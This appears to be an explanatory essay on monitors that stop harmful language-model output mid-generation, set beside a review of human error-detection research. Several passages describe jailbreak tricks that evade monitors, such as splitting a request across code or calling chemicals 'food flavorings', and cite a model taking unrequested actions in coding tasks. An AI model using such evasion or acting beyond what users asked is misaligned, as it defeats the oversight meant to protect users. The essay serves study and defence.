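# Monitors that catch harmful AI output while it is being generated

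## What it means to catch a harmful output while it is being written

A mid-generation monitor scores a language model's response for harm while the model is still writing it, so that the company running the model can cut the response short. These monitors back up the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. They are possible because language models produce text one small piece at a time.

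### How a response comes into being

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a user's prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) states that the token at step *i* depends only on the prompt and on tokens 1 to *i* − 1. A 300-token response therefore takes 300 steps, and at step 150 the second half does not exist yet.

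In each round, the computation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 188,000 numbers for every token. The user never sees the activations, but whoever runs the model can copy them as they appear with almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway. Much of the case for monitoring them depends on whether they indicate where a response is heading before the words do.

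OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for software developers, describes two ways to deliver a model's output. By default, OpenAI's servers generate the entire output before sending it. Developers can instead choose streaming, which sends the beginning of the response while the model is still producing the rest. Chat products generally stream because people dislike waiting in front of a blank screen. However, nobody can recall a token once it has left the server. An application can hide the paragraph, but by then the user may have read or copied it, or a program receiving the output may have saved it.

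### When a check can run

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel and treats naming the murderer as a harmful output. The spoiler stands in for something worse that, like the spoiler, nobody can unread. A reader asks why people like the ending so much. The response is 120 tokens long. The first 60 describe the village, the victim and the inspector. Token 61 begins a sentence about the twist, and token 70 is the murderer's name.

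A check on the prompt runs before the model writes its first token and has the complete prompt to work with. If it blocks the request, the model writes no harmful response. But the reader's question is innocent, and many good answers to it would keep the secret, so a publisher that checks only the prompt must either refuse all questions about the ending or let this one through. A prompt and its response can also differ in harmfulness. FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 labelled exchanges that Li and colleagues built, contains 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts and 160 harmful responses to harmless ones. These counts don't measure how often either happens in ordinary use, because the researchers assembled the collection deliberately, partly with a model stripped of its safety training. Users can also disguise a prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered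 a forbidden request across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. They found that such attacks often became detectable only after the model began to respond.

A check during generation examines the response as it is being written. If the publisher streams each token immediately, an alarm at token 64 stops the response before the name appears, while an alarm at token 75 comes after the reader has seen the name and blocks only the explanation. Cloud providers offer this kind of streaming as an option. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode, in which pieces of the response go out immediately while the filter works in the background and blocks later pieces once it detects harmful content. Microsoft (2023) warned that its own asynchronous filter could let through harmful passages that the ordinary filter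 would have stopped, and offered it only to approved customers.

The publisher could also hold some text back. With a buffer of 20 tokens, an alarm at token 75 is early enough, because the reader has seen nothing past token 55. AWS's default, synchronous mode holds text back by collecting one or more pieces of the response and scanning them before releasing them. Every reader has to wait for the scan, including the great majority whose responses are harmless. The scan also offers little protection against a piece that looks harmless by itself but turns out to matter three sentences later, since AWS has already sent it by then. Holding back the complete response avoids this problem but makes the wait as long as possible.

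A check that runs after the response ends can read the whole response and has no deadline, so it can be slow and use a lot of computation. Anthropic's plan for safeguards against chemical, biological and similar weapons pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run offline to identify attempts to get around the safeguards. According to OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, a developer who gets a late result can filter the content, send the case for review, or act against the account that submitted it. If the publisher streamed the answer, these steps come too late for the reader who now knows the murderer, but they may help with the next reader.

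Companies combine several of these checks because they expect each one to miss different things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that act during an interaction, as well as trained refusals and analysis of misuse after the fact.

Any check that runs mid-response faces two complications. The first is that the alarm has to stop the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker seemed to have beaten the system completely. The classifier had flagged the content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag, which is longer than the entire response in the spoiler example.

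The other complication is that the monitor must judge a fragment. OpenAI warns developers in its streaming guide that partial responses may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers alongside a response arrive only once the full output is available. Harmful responses also consist mostly of ordinary words. In FineHarm, harmful words make up about 33% of the harmful responses to harmful prompts and are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. The exact figure means little, because Li and colleagues labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful and every preposition as harmless. But more than half of the sentences in those responses were also harmless. A monitor can wait until a response has become harmful, or it can try to predict that it will. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) does the latter by training a text classifier to estimate how harmful the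 likely continuations of a fragment are.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Monitors differ in what they take as input. A text classifier is a separate model that judges harm by reading the written text. A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as its input. In the simplest, linear kind, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

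score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations for a token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and σ is the squeezing function. Training uses many examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe's scores match the labels as closely as possible.

Either kind of monitor produces a score, and a score does nothing until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm and disturbs more innocent users. Suppose a monitor with some fixed threshold watches 10,000 exchanges (an exchange is a prompt together with its response), of which 100 are harmful:

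| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, in this case 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that it flags, 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%. Companies often publish the flag rate because they can measure it without knowing which exchanges were harmful.

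More than half of the alarms are false, even though these numbers look good. If only 10 of the 10,000 exchanges were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Operators face something closer to this second case because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic.

The table counts exchanges, which also matters because a mid-generation monitor scores every token and a single score above the threshold can end the response. If a monitor wrongly fired on one harmless token in 100,000 and its errors were independent, it would stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses. Neighbouring tokens tend to produce similar scores, so the errors cluster and the true figure would be lower, but a long response still gives a monitor many more chances to be wrong than a short one.

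To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every harmful example when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a monitor that scores 2% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the other 98% below every harmful one has an AUROC of 0.98, but it will catch nothing if the operator requires a false alarm rate under 2%.

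### What the monitor is looking for

"Harmful output" covers at least three different targets, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

Most published work on stopping responses midway concerns dangerous content that a user asks for, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The user is the adversary here and often uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the model's safeguards. The harm is in the text, so a knowledgeable person who reads the exchange can usually tell whether it is harmful, which makes it feasible to collect labels.

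Deception by the model is harder to label. If the publisher's chatbot tells a reader that the novel has no twist, the sentence looks bland. It is deceptive only if the model has information to the contrary and misleads the reader anyway, and the text alone may not show whether that happened. This is one reason researchers are interested in the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected deceptive intent.

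The remaining target is unauthorised action by an agent, meaning a model that can operate software as well as write. For example, the chatbot might have access to the publisher's email and send the unpublished sequel to a reviewer while answering a question about the release date. The email does the harm, even though the text shown to the reader is harmless. A monitor therefore has until the email goes out to catch the problem, and the software can hold the command for inspection without interrupting any text. *AASE* (2026) proposes this sort of gate, with probes that check an agent's actions for signs of prompt injection (instructions that an outsider has planted in the material the agent reads). Agents can also take unauthorised actions without an outsider's involvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take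 or attempt actions that the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely.

### From research instrument to safeguard

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and measured how well each classifier could identify the image from that layer's activations alone. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, rarely rising in between. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and made sure the measurements never influenced the network. A probe used in a safety monitor also leaves the activations unchanged, but the system can stop the response based on the probe's output.

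By 2024 researchers were testing probes in this role, and *Activation Monitoring* found them competitive with strong text classifiers. But the first prominent system for stopping responses midway read text. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic combined a classifier for prompts with a language model that classified outputs. At each token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete response would be harmful, and it stopped the response when the estimate passed a threshold. Running additional language models on all traffic takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work aimed to reduce it. Later that year, Anthropic tested classifiers that reuse the main model's internal representations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes performed comparably to monitors built from medium-sized language models while using six orders of magnitude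 less compute.

Two studies published in January 2026 described probes for production use. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a linear probe that monitors every exchange with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 during generation and passes suspicious cases to a text classifier. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, described probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The two architectures are similar, and the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) called the designs strikingly similar, but the Google DeepMind study covers only prompts. Kramár and colleagues state that they did not investigate whether their methods could flag a response partway through. Their results are therefore evidence that probes can work at scale and at low cost, but they do not show how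 well probes judge an unfinished answer.

OpenAI followed in July 2026 with activation classifiers for the two larger GPT-5.6 models. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an alarm from these classifiers pauses the response, and a separate reasoning model then decides whether to allow or withhold it.

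## How people detect and stop their own errors

People often notice their own mistakes before anyone points them out, sometimes fast enough to cut off a wrong word or movement. Psychologists have run experiments on this ability since the 1960s. They disagree about whether speakers catch slips by listening to themselves or by detecting a problem in the process that produces the words. The first method resembles a text classifier, and the second resembles a probe.

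### Errors that people correct at once

Much of the evidence comes from tasks so easy that most mistakes are due to haste. A participant sees a letter or an arrow and must press one of two keys as fast as possible. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes experiments in which the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt asked people to signal whenever they noticed an error. In one experiment, young adults who had a second before the next stimulus reported 79% of their errors and took about 700 milliseconds to do so. When the next stimulus came 150 milliseconds after the error, they reported only 56%, even though they had been told to ignore that stimulus.

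Correcting an error was easier than reporting it. Participants took about 250 milliseconds on average to press the key they should have pressed, and in an earlier experiment corrections often came within 20 milliseconds. People corrected themselves even when the experimenters had asked them not to. Twenty milliseconds is too little time to notice a mistake, choose a remedy and begin a new movement, so the correct response must already have been under way.

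Rabbitt and Vyas compared error correction to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in, then learns from the late votes that the decision was wrong. If this is right, people should correct more errors when the stimulus stays visible for longer, because more evidence can still arrive after the key press, and Rabbitt and Vyas found that they did.

### Conflict as a warning signal

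Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, argued that theories of concentration explained how people focus on a task but not how the mind detects that it needs more focus. This left the theories relying on a homunculus, a little person in the head who just knows when to step in. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that response conflict, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, triggers the increase in focus. A system can detect this conflict without any information about which response is correct.

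Botvinick and colleagues drew their evidence largely from brain scans. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in green because they can't help reading it. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is more active when the word and the colour disagree. It is also more active when people choose among several acceptable answers and when they make errors. The researchers argued that all three situations involve conflict.

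They and Yeung's group simulated the flanker task to make the idea precise. In this task, a participant sees a row of five letters and responds only to the middle one, pressing the left key for H and the right key for S. The row HHHHH is congruent because every letter calls for the same key. SSHSS is incongruent, and people respond to it more slowly and make more errors. The simulation is a small neural network with one unit for each response. The letters activate the response units, the two units inhibit each other, and the network produces a response when the activation of that response's unit passes a threshold.

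The model measures conflict as

conflict = −Σ Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two responses, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The weight is negative because the responses inhibit each other, and the minus sign in front makes the result positive. With two responses, the double sum counts the same pair twice. In *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) use a weight of −3 in their version of the model, so conflict equals 6 times the product of the activations. They treat any negative result as zero. If the left response has an activation of 0.5 and the right has 0.02, conflict is 0.06. If both have 0.3, it is 0.54.

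Conflict occurs at different times in correct and wrong responses. The activations below are invented, but the weight is the same and the response threshold of 0.18 is from Pfister and colleagues.

| Time from key press | Correct trial: activation of correct and wrong response | Conflict | Error trial: activation of correct and wrong response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms before | 0.14 and 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 and 0.14 | 0.03 |
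| At the press | 0.18 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 and 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50 ms after | 0.40 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 100 ms after | 0.60 and −0.05 | 0 | 0.35 and 0.06 | 0.13 |

On the correct trial, the outer letters activate the wrong response for a while, but the correct response overtakes it and triggers the key press. The correct response then keeps growing and suppresses the wrong one, so the conflict ends almost as soon as the finger moves. On the error trial, the wrong response reaches the threshold before the participant has properly taken in the middle letter. Evidence from that letter keeps arriving, so the correct response grows while the wrong one is still strong, and conflict peaks after the press.

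Strong conflict after a response is thus a sign that the response was wrong. Yeung and colleagues found that this sign alone was enough to detect the network's errors reliably. But it works only for errors that further processing would correct. A participant who has misunderstood the instructions and thinks H goes with the right-hand key will press that key without any conflict before or after the response.

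### The brain's response to a mistake

In the early 1990s, two research groups recording electrical activity from the scalp found a brief negative voltage when people pressed the wrong key. This error-related negativity, or ERN, begins around the moment of the error, often slightly before it, and peaks within about a tenth of a second. It appears whether people see or hear the stimulus, and regardless of how they respond. It is larger when the experimenter stresses accuracy over speed. It most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex.

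Yeung and colleagues proposed that the ERN reflects the conflict that follows an error. Critics had already pointed out that a correct response to SSHSS also involves conflict, so a similar negative voltage should follow it, but most studies had found none. The simulation showed that conflict on correct trials comes before the response, so researchers had been looking too late. Yeung and colleagues ran a new experiment and found the predicted pattern in the N2, an earlier negative voltage.

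Errors on congruent rows produced a larger ERN than errors on incongruent rows, which was also awkward because incongruent rows are designed to create conflict. The simulation reproduced this result too. After a wrong press on HHHHH, all five letters support the correct response, so it becomes strongly active and conflicts with the wrong one. The conflict is weaker after a wrong press on SSHSS because four of the letters still support the wrong response.

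The conflict account has several rivals, which Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022) compare in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*. In the oldest, the brain compares the response it should have made with a copy of the command it actually sent, and the ERN signals a mismatch. One objection is that a brain that already had the correct response available should have made it in the first place. Supporters reply, much as Rabbitt did, that the correct response becomes available only after a hasty error. In a third account, the ERN is a reward prediction error, a learning signal that arises when events turn out worse than expected. The chemical messenger dopamine is central to this account, but in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023) describe the evidence linking dopamine to the ERN as mixed.

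Researchers later found a small negative voltage after correct responses too. If this is a weak ERN, it is a problem for all three accounts. A correct trial has no mismatch and no worse-than-expected outcome, and the conflict model puts the conflict before the response, whereas this voltage peaks after it. The problem disappears if the voltage comes from some other process. Vidal and colleagues also describe models in which the signal reflects surprise, whether the outcome is good or bad. In one experiment, 80% of the responses were for one hand. When a trial unexpectedly required the other hand, the voltage after correct responses rose to nearly the size of the voltage after errors, which fits the surprise models well. LoTemplio and colleagues think that error detection and conflict may both contribute to the ERN.

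### Trouble with the formula and with the muscles

The conflict formula can also give the same value whether two responses are tied or one is far ahead. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, points out that activations of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same product, 0.09, as activations of 0.1 and 0.9. The difference between the two activations is a better measure here, because it is 0 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second.

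Nozari raised this point to defend conflict monitoring. Burle and colleagues had recorded muscle activity in both hands. They looked at trials on which the wrong hand's muscle twitched, too weakly to press the key, before the other hand responded correctly. They measured conflict with the product formula, using the overlap in time between the two bursts of muscle activity, and found that the ERN got smaller as conflict got larger, whereas the conflict account predicts that it should get larger.

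Nozari criticizes the formula and also replies that the bursts in these data did not overlap, so the data did not meet the assumptions of the model being tested. She also doubts that the time between the twitch and the correct press measures conflict. A strong false start takes longer to override, so the delay may indicate only how strong the false start was. These are reasonable objections to the muscle study, but the one about the formula also weakens the case for her own side, because Botvinick's and Yeung's simulations, some of the best support for the theory, used the same product.

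These replies do not address other evidence against the theory. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) cites a brain-scanning experiment in which the anterior cingulate was more active on neutral trials than on congruent ones, although neither involves response conflict. In another experiment, it became active when a cue merely signaled that a congruent stimulus was coming.

Roelofs also disputes how conflict affects later trials. People suffer less interference on an incongruent trial if the previous trial was incongruent too, and Botvinick and colleagues explained this as conflict making people concentrate harder. But experiments that added neutral trials found equally little interference after neutral and incongruent trials, which suggests that congruent trials make people relax and conflict has no further effect. Nozari cites a study by Jiménez and Méndez in favour of the conflict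 explanation. Roelofs replies in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) by quoting Jiménez and Méndez, who found that people relied more and more on the irrelevant features of the stimuli over a run of congruent trials, but did not seem to get better at resisting them over a run of incongruent ones. Roelofs has the stronger argument here, but it counts only against the claim that conflict regulates attention and leaves open whether conflict can reveal an error.

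### From signal to awareness and action

In an experiment where people typed words from dictation without seeing the result, Nozari and her colleagues found that an ERN can appear after errors that people do not consciously notice. In a series of typing experiments, participants who had just corrected an error were unaware of having made one in 10–20% of cases. Roelofs points to a review by Wessel, which concluded that the ERN is often larger for errors that people notice, so it is wrong to call it unrelated to awareness. The ERN findings are compatible because a signal can occur without awareness and still make awareness more likely as it grows.

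In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) treat error awareness as a decision that a person reaches once evidence of a mistake builds up to a threshold. In their experiment, 18 people judged which of two boxes was brighter and then reported whether they had made an error. People were worse at detecting their own errors when they were under less time pressure. Steinhauser and Yeung's explanation is that a cautious person responds only when the evidence favors one answer by a large margin. If that answer is wrong, evidence for the correct one takes longer to catch up, so the evidence of an error is weaker and arrives later.

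A strong error signal in the brain may not make people more accurate afterward. People tend to slow down after an error, and a study of 874 participants found that they slowed more on trials that followed a larger error-related negativity (ERN). However, LoTemplio and colleagues report that many studies found no gain in accuracy from slowing down. Some researchers now think errors slow people by distracting them, particularly when the next stimulus follows quickly.

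### Slips of the tongue

Monitoring speech for errors is harder than monitoring key presses because speakers choose from thousands of words and can make errors in meaning, grammar or sound. Speakers nevertheless revise roughly one utterance in ten, according to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020).

According to the psychologist Willem Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers monitor themselves with the same system they use to understand other people. They hear what they said, compare it with what they meant, and stop if something is wrong. An advantage of the theory is that it doesn't require a separate mechanism for detecting errors.

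Hearing cannot be the only way speakers catch their own errors, because it is too slow to explain the fastest interruptions. Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that a speaker needs 350–400 milliseconds to hear an error, recognise it and stop. Measured interruption times have two peaks, one around 140 milliseconds after the error begins and another about half a second later. In an extreme case, a speaker who means "horizontal" says only the "v" of "vertical" before switching to the right word.

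Levelt's theory allows for this with an inner loop, in which the comprehension system also receives the planned words before the speaker says them. Hartsuiker and Kolk simulated the theory and found that it could produce interruptions as fast as those of real speakers, but only when the inner loop was working. The peak at 140 milliseconds is therefore good evidence that people monitor something other than the sound of their voice, but it does not show whether they use comprehension to do so.

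Experiments with loud noise, which prevents speakers from hearing themselves, show that hearing helps people catch some errors. In one, speakers noticed 72% of their voicing errors (such as "b" for "p") under normal conditions but only 19% with noise. Detection of errors in where the mouth forms a consonant fell only from 92% to 84%, perhaps because speakers can feel those errors. If the later peak in interruption times came from hearing, noise should reduce it, but Nooteboom and Quené found that noise had no effect on how often speakers detected errors late.

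### Conflict inside speech production

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed that speakers detect many errors from conflict among the words and sounds competing for selection. In their computer model, which Roelofs describes, a picture of a cat activates features such as "feline" and "meowing". These activate the word "cat" and, more weakly, related words such as "dog". After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word and measures how much more active it is than the next most active word. Eight steps later, it does the same for the individual sounds. A small difference means high conflict, and if conflict exceeds a set threshold, the model classifies the word as an error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that one such threshold caught about half of the model's errors while raising a false alarm on fewer than 1% of correct words.

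Nozari begins her case for this approach by arguing that any monitor that makes comparisons needs two separate representations, one of what the speaker intended and one of what the speaker produced. She accepts that the brain has both for speech sounds, where commands to the mouth differ from the resulting sounds and sensations, but she knows of no evidence that it has both for whole words. A monitor that detects conflict doesn't need both, because conflict indicates that something is probably wrong without indicating what would be right. Nozari compares it to a smoke detector, which works without any knowledge of fire.

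People sometimes reject a word without having a better one. A study of people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, found that they responded with a bare "no" to 38% of their errors of meaning and 8% of their errors of sound. These rejections also came faster than repairs. A warning signal explains this more easily than a comparison against the correct word does.

Roelofs defends the comprehension-based theory with a model that compares representations at different levels. The speaker chooses the concept of a cat, the comprehension system recognises the planned word, and a simple rule checks whether the two correspond. This avoids much of Nozari's objection, because a concept and a word are already different representations. The two then disagree, mostly over labels, about whether his model is comprehension-based. Nozari says it is not really, because Levelt's monitoring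 was conscious and deliberate and Roelofs's need not be. Roelofs answers in his rejoinder that using the comprehension system is what defines such a theory.

### Evidence from aphasia

If people use comprehension to monitor their speech, those who understand speech poorly should also be poor at catching their own errors. Many patients do not fit this pattern. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman with normal hearing who had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech and other sounds. She still corrected many of her own sound errors but ignored her errors of meaning. Other patients understood speech well and could catch someone else's errors but missed their own.

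Roelofs argues that his theory can explain both kinds of patient. Self-monitoring requires a comparison as well as comprehension, so damage to the comparison could leave a person able to understand others but unable to catch their own slips. The speaker's own plans reach the comprehension system from inside, so they could still get through when sounds from outside do not. This explanation is coherent, and the woman did well on tests of inner speech, such as picking out pictures whose names rhymed. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because neither good nor bad comprehension now leads to a firm prediction about monitoring.

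Nozari, Dell and Schwartz's model predicts that conflict is informative only where production works fairly well. If the connections between meanings and words are weak, correct and incorrect attempts both produce a lot of conflict, and the monitor cannot tell them apart. Across 29 people with aphasia, the estimated strength of these connections predicted how many errors of meaning each person caught, while comprehension scores and the strength of the connections between words and sounds did not. The strength of the connections between words and sounds did predict how many errors of sound each person caught. A study of 62 children replicated the result for errors of meaning.

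Roelofs objects that the patients had already said the wrong word aloud before they rejected or corrected it, so they may have noticed the error by hearing it. Nozari replies that a monitor with access only to finished speech would not produce such a specific link between each type of error and one part of production. Her reply is persuasive on this point, but the wider evidence is mixed. Roelofs cites a study of 48 stroke patients in which comprehension and self-monitoring were in fact correlated.

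Gauvin and Hartsuiker note that the conflict account also leaves gaps, since it does not explain how a speaker finds the right word after detecting a wrong one, or how people notice errors in what others say. Nozari herself doubts that any single mechanism could do all this. She expects conflict to matter most in choosing words, sensory feedback in controlling the mouth, and comprehension in judging such things as whether a sentence suits the listener.

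### Slips that speakers suppress

The interruptions described so far come after the speaker has begun the wrong word. To find out whether people also catch errors before speaking, experimenters have tried to make them say something embarrassing. Participants silently read several word pairs with the same two initials, then read aloud a pair with those initials reversed, which makes them more likely to swap the sounds. Swapping them produces a vulgar phrase for some pairs, such as "tool kits", and a harmless one for others, such as "tool carts".

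Motley, Camden and Baars found that people made fewer of these swaps when the result would be taboo. Their participants' skin also conducted electricity better on the taboo trials, a sign of emotional arousal. Gauvin and Hartsuiker note that this happened even when no slip occurred. Apparently the participants had formed the taboo phrase internally and held it back.

In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms* (2020), Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 German students while recording their brain activity. The students swapped sounds on 0.43% of the taboo trials and 0.91% of the neutral ones. The taboo pairs produced a larger negative voltage at the front of the scalp 600 to 800 milliseconds after they appeared. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues interpret this as stronger conflict between the correct and the swapped phrase.

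The difference in slips was statistically significant, but slips were rare, averaging about two per student over more than 300 trials, and an earlier study had found more taboo slips than neutral ones. The brain evidence is weaker, because the difference between taboo and neutral pairs was not significant across the six electrodes together and was significant at only one when each was tested separately. The skin response is the best evidence that people detect the taboo phrase internally, though arousal alone does not show that a monitor stopped it.

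### A race between going and stopping

Detecting an error prevents it only if the person can still stop. Psychologists measure this ability with the stop-signal task. Participants press a key as soon as an arrow appears, but on about a quarter of the trials a tone after the arrow signals them not to press. According to *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, the task measures the ability to cancel an action already started, whereas most tests of impulsiveness measure the ability to refrain from starting one.

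The usual explanation is a race between a "go" process, which the arrow starts, and a "stop" process, which the tone starts. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* summarises Logan and Cowan's model, in which the two processes run independently and the outcome depends on which finishes first.

The race between responding and stopping makes it possible to calculate how long stopping takes, even though a successful stop produces no response to time. In an experiment on sleep deprivation, *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, the stop tone first came 250 milliseconds after the arrow. The software then adjusted the delay in steps of 50 milliseconds until participants failed to stop about half the time. If a person reaches this point with a delay of 250 milliseconds, and their median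 response time without a tone is 470 milliseconds, the stop process must finish about 470 milliseconds after the arrow. It began at 250, so stopping takes about 220 milliseconds. If the person fails to stop at a different rate, the calculation uses the matching percentile of response times instead of the median, as *A Comparison of Acute Neurocognitive and Psychotomimetic Effects of a Synthetic Cannabinoid* describes.

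If the tone comes at 350 milliseconds instead, the stop process finishes at 570 milliseconds, too late to prevent any response that would normally take less time. The person can stop as quickly as before and fails more often only because the tone came later.

### Cutting a wrong key press short

In the stop-signal task, the signal to stop comes from outside. Pfister and colleagues looked at whether people also cancel an action when they detect the error themselves. They recorded when participants pressed and released a key. The 30 people in the analysis classified letters under a 600-millisecond deadline and pressed the wrong key on about 10% of trials. They held the correct key for 142 milliseconds on average and the wrong one for 120. How long a press lasted was almost unrelated to how quickly it began, so the shorter presses were not just a side effect of hurrying.

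The error-related negativity (ERN) was larger and peaked earlier after short wrong key presses than after long ones. It averaged −4.18 microvolts and peaked at 52 milliseconds after short presses, compared with −1.16 microvolts and 75 milliseconds after long ones. Pfister and colleagues then separated the brain activity tied to pressing the key from the activity tied to releasing it. Both showed an error signal, but the difference between errors and correct responses was about 10 microvolts for the press and 1.5 for the release.

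Pfister and colleagues tested whether conflict could explain this by running the flanker model, adapted to their task, on 34 simulated participants. A wrong response in the model should be short, because the correct one soon suppresses it. The simulated conflict also produced a signal like the ERN at the start of a wrong press, but nothing at the release. They conclude that the ERN has two parts, one reflecting detection of the error and the other the effort to cancel it.

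The data support the claim that conflict alone does not explain the whole ERN. It is plausible that the rest reflects cancellation, but this is less certain because the experimenters observed that short presses and large signals occur together but did not manipulate either one. The cancellation came too late to prevent the error, since it shortened the press by 22 milliseconds after the computer had recorded the wrong key.

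## Choosing what the monitor reads: the text or the model's internal state

The psychologists' dispute over how speakers catch slips closely parallels the choice between two kinds of monitor. A text classifier works from the words, much as speakers in Levelt's account catch slips by listening to themselves. A probe uses information that arises before the words are chosen, as does the conflict monitor proposed by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz. Engineers have an easier job than psychologists because they can build both kinds and compare them, rather than having to find out which mechanism people have.

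### How far the comparison goes

According to Nozari, a strength of Levelt's theory is that one system monitors both the speaker's own words and other people's. Text classifiers have the same advantage, because one classifier can monitor several models, including models whose owners will not share the activations. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a company that builds an entirely new model has to train a new probe.

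A monitor that reads only the text of a response can also miss what the words refer to. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to call its chemicals "food flavorings", which made the response look harmless to a classifier that saw only the response. After the researchers gave the classifier the prompt as well, attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. A probe doesn't need to be given the prompt separately, because it reads the model's activations, and the activations for each token depend on all the text before it, including the prompt.

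Unlike a conflict monitor, a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. A conflict monitor calculates how closely the leading responses are matched, so someone has to decide how much conflict should trigger an alarm, but it doesn't need examples of past errors. A probe learns to detect whatever distinguishes the examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. If the labellers marked every mention of poison as harmful, the probe would learn to detect mentions of poison rather than harm.

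Harm also differs from error, and conflict reveals only responses that further processing would correct. A model may have nothing in it that opposes a dangerous answer, because a jailbreak has left it with no tendency to refuse or somebody has removed its safety training. Each token of the answer can then be much more probable than any alternative, so conflict stays low. Conflict can also be high for harmless reasons, as when "big" and "large" would both fit. A probe trained on labels for harm can in principle flag the dangerous answer and ignore the synonyms.

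The timing also differs. In the flanker task, late evidence creates conflict after the key press, but a language model finishes its computation for a token before it picks that token, so it gets no late evidence about the choice. Any sign of a mistake can therefore appear only in that computation or in the activations for later tokens, which the model computes with the mistake already in the text.

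### Looking for conflict in language models

Models suffer from interference when two signals conflict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models that accept images and text on Stroop tasks, flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" across it. The models answered 85.2% of the questions correctly when the signals agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. In harder versions with two conflicts at once, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 29.7%.

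Larger models handled the ordinary conflicts much better than smaller ones. On the harder versions, small models did no better than chance, whether or not the signals agreed. Large models did well when the signals agreed but worse than chance when they conflicted. Wang and colleagues compare this with people who have to answer very quickly and go through a stage in which they follow the misleading signal.

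Scores below chance are good evidence of interference, because a model that had failed to understand the question would score close to chance. The results show that a misleading signal can pull a model towards a particular wrong answer. But Wang and colleagues measured only the final answers, so the results do not show whether the model's activations contain a usable warning when this happens. The comparison with human timing is also indirect, because it uses model size as a stand-in for thinking time and does not follow any one model's processing from moment to moment.

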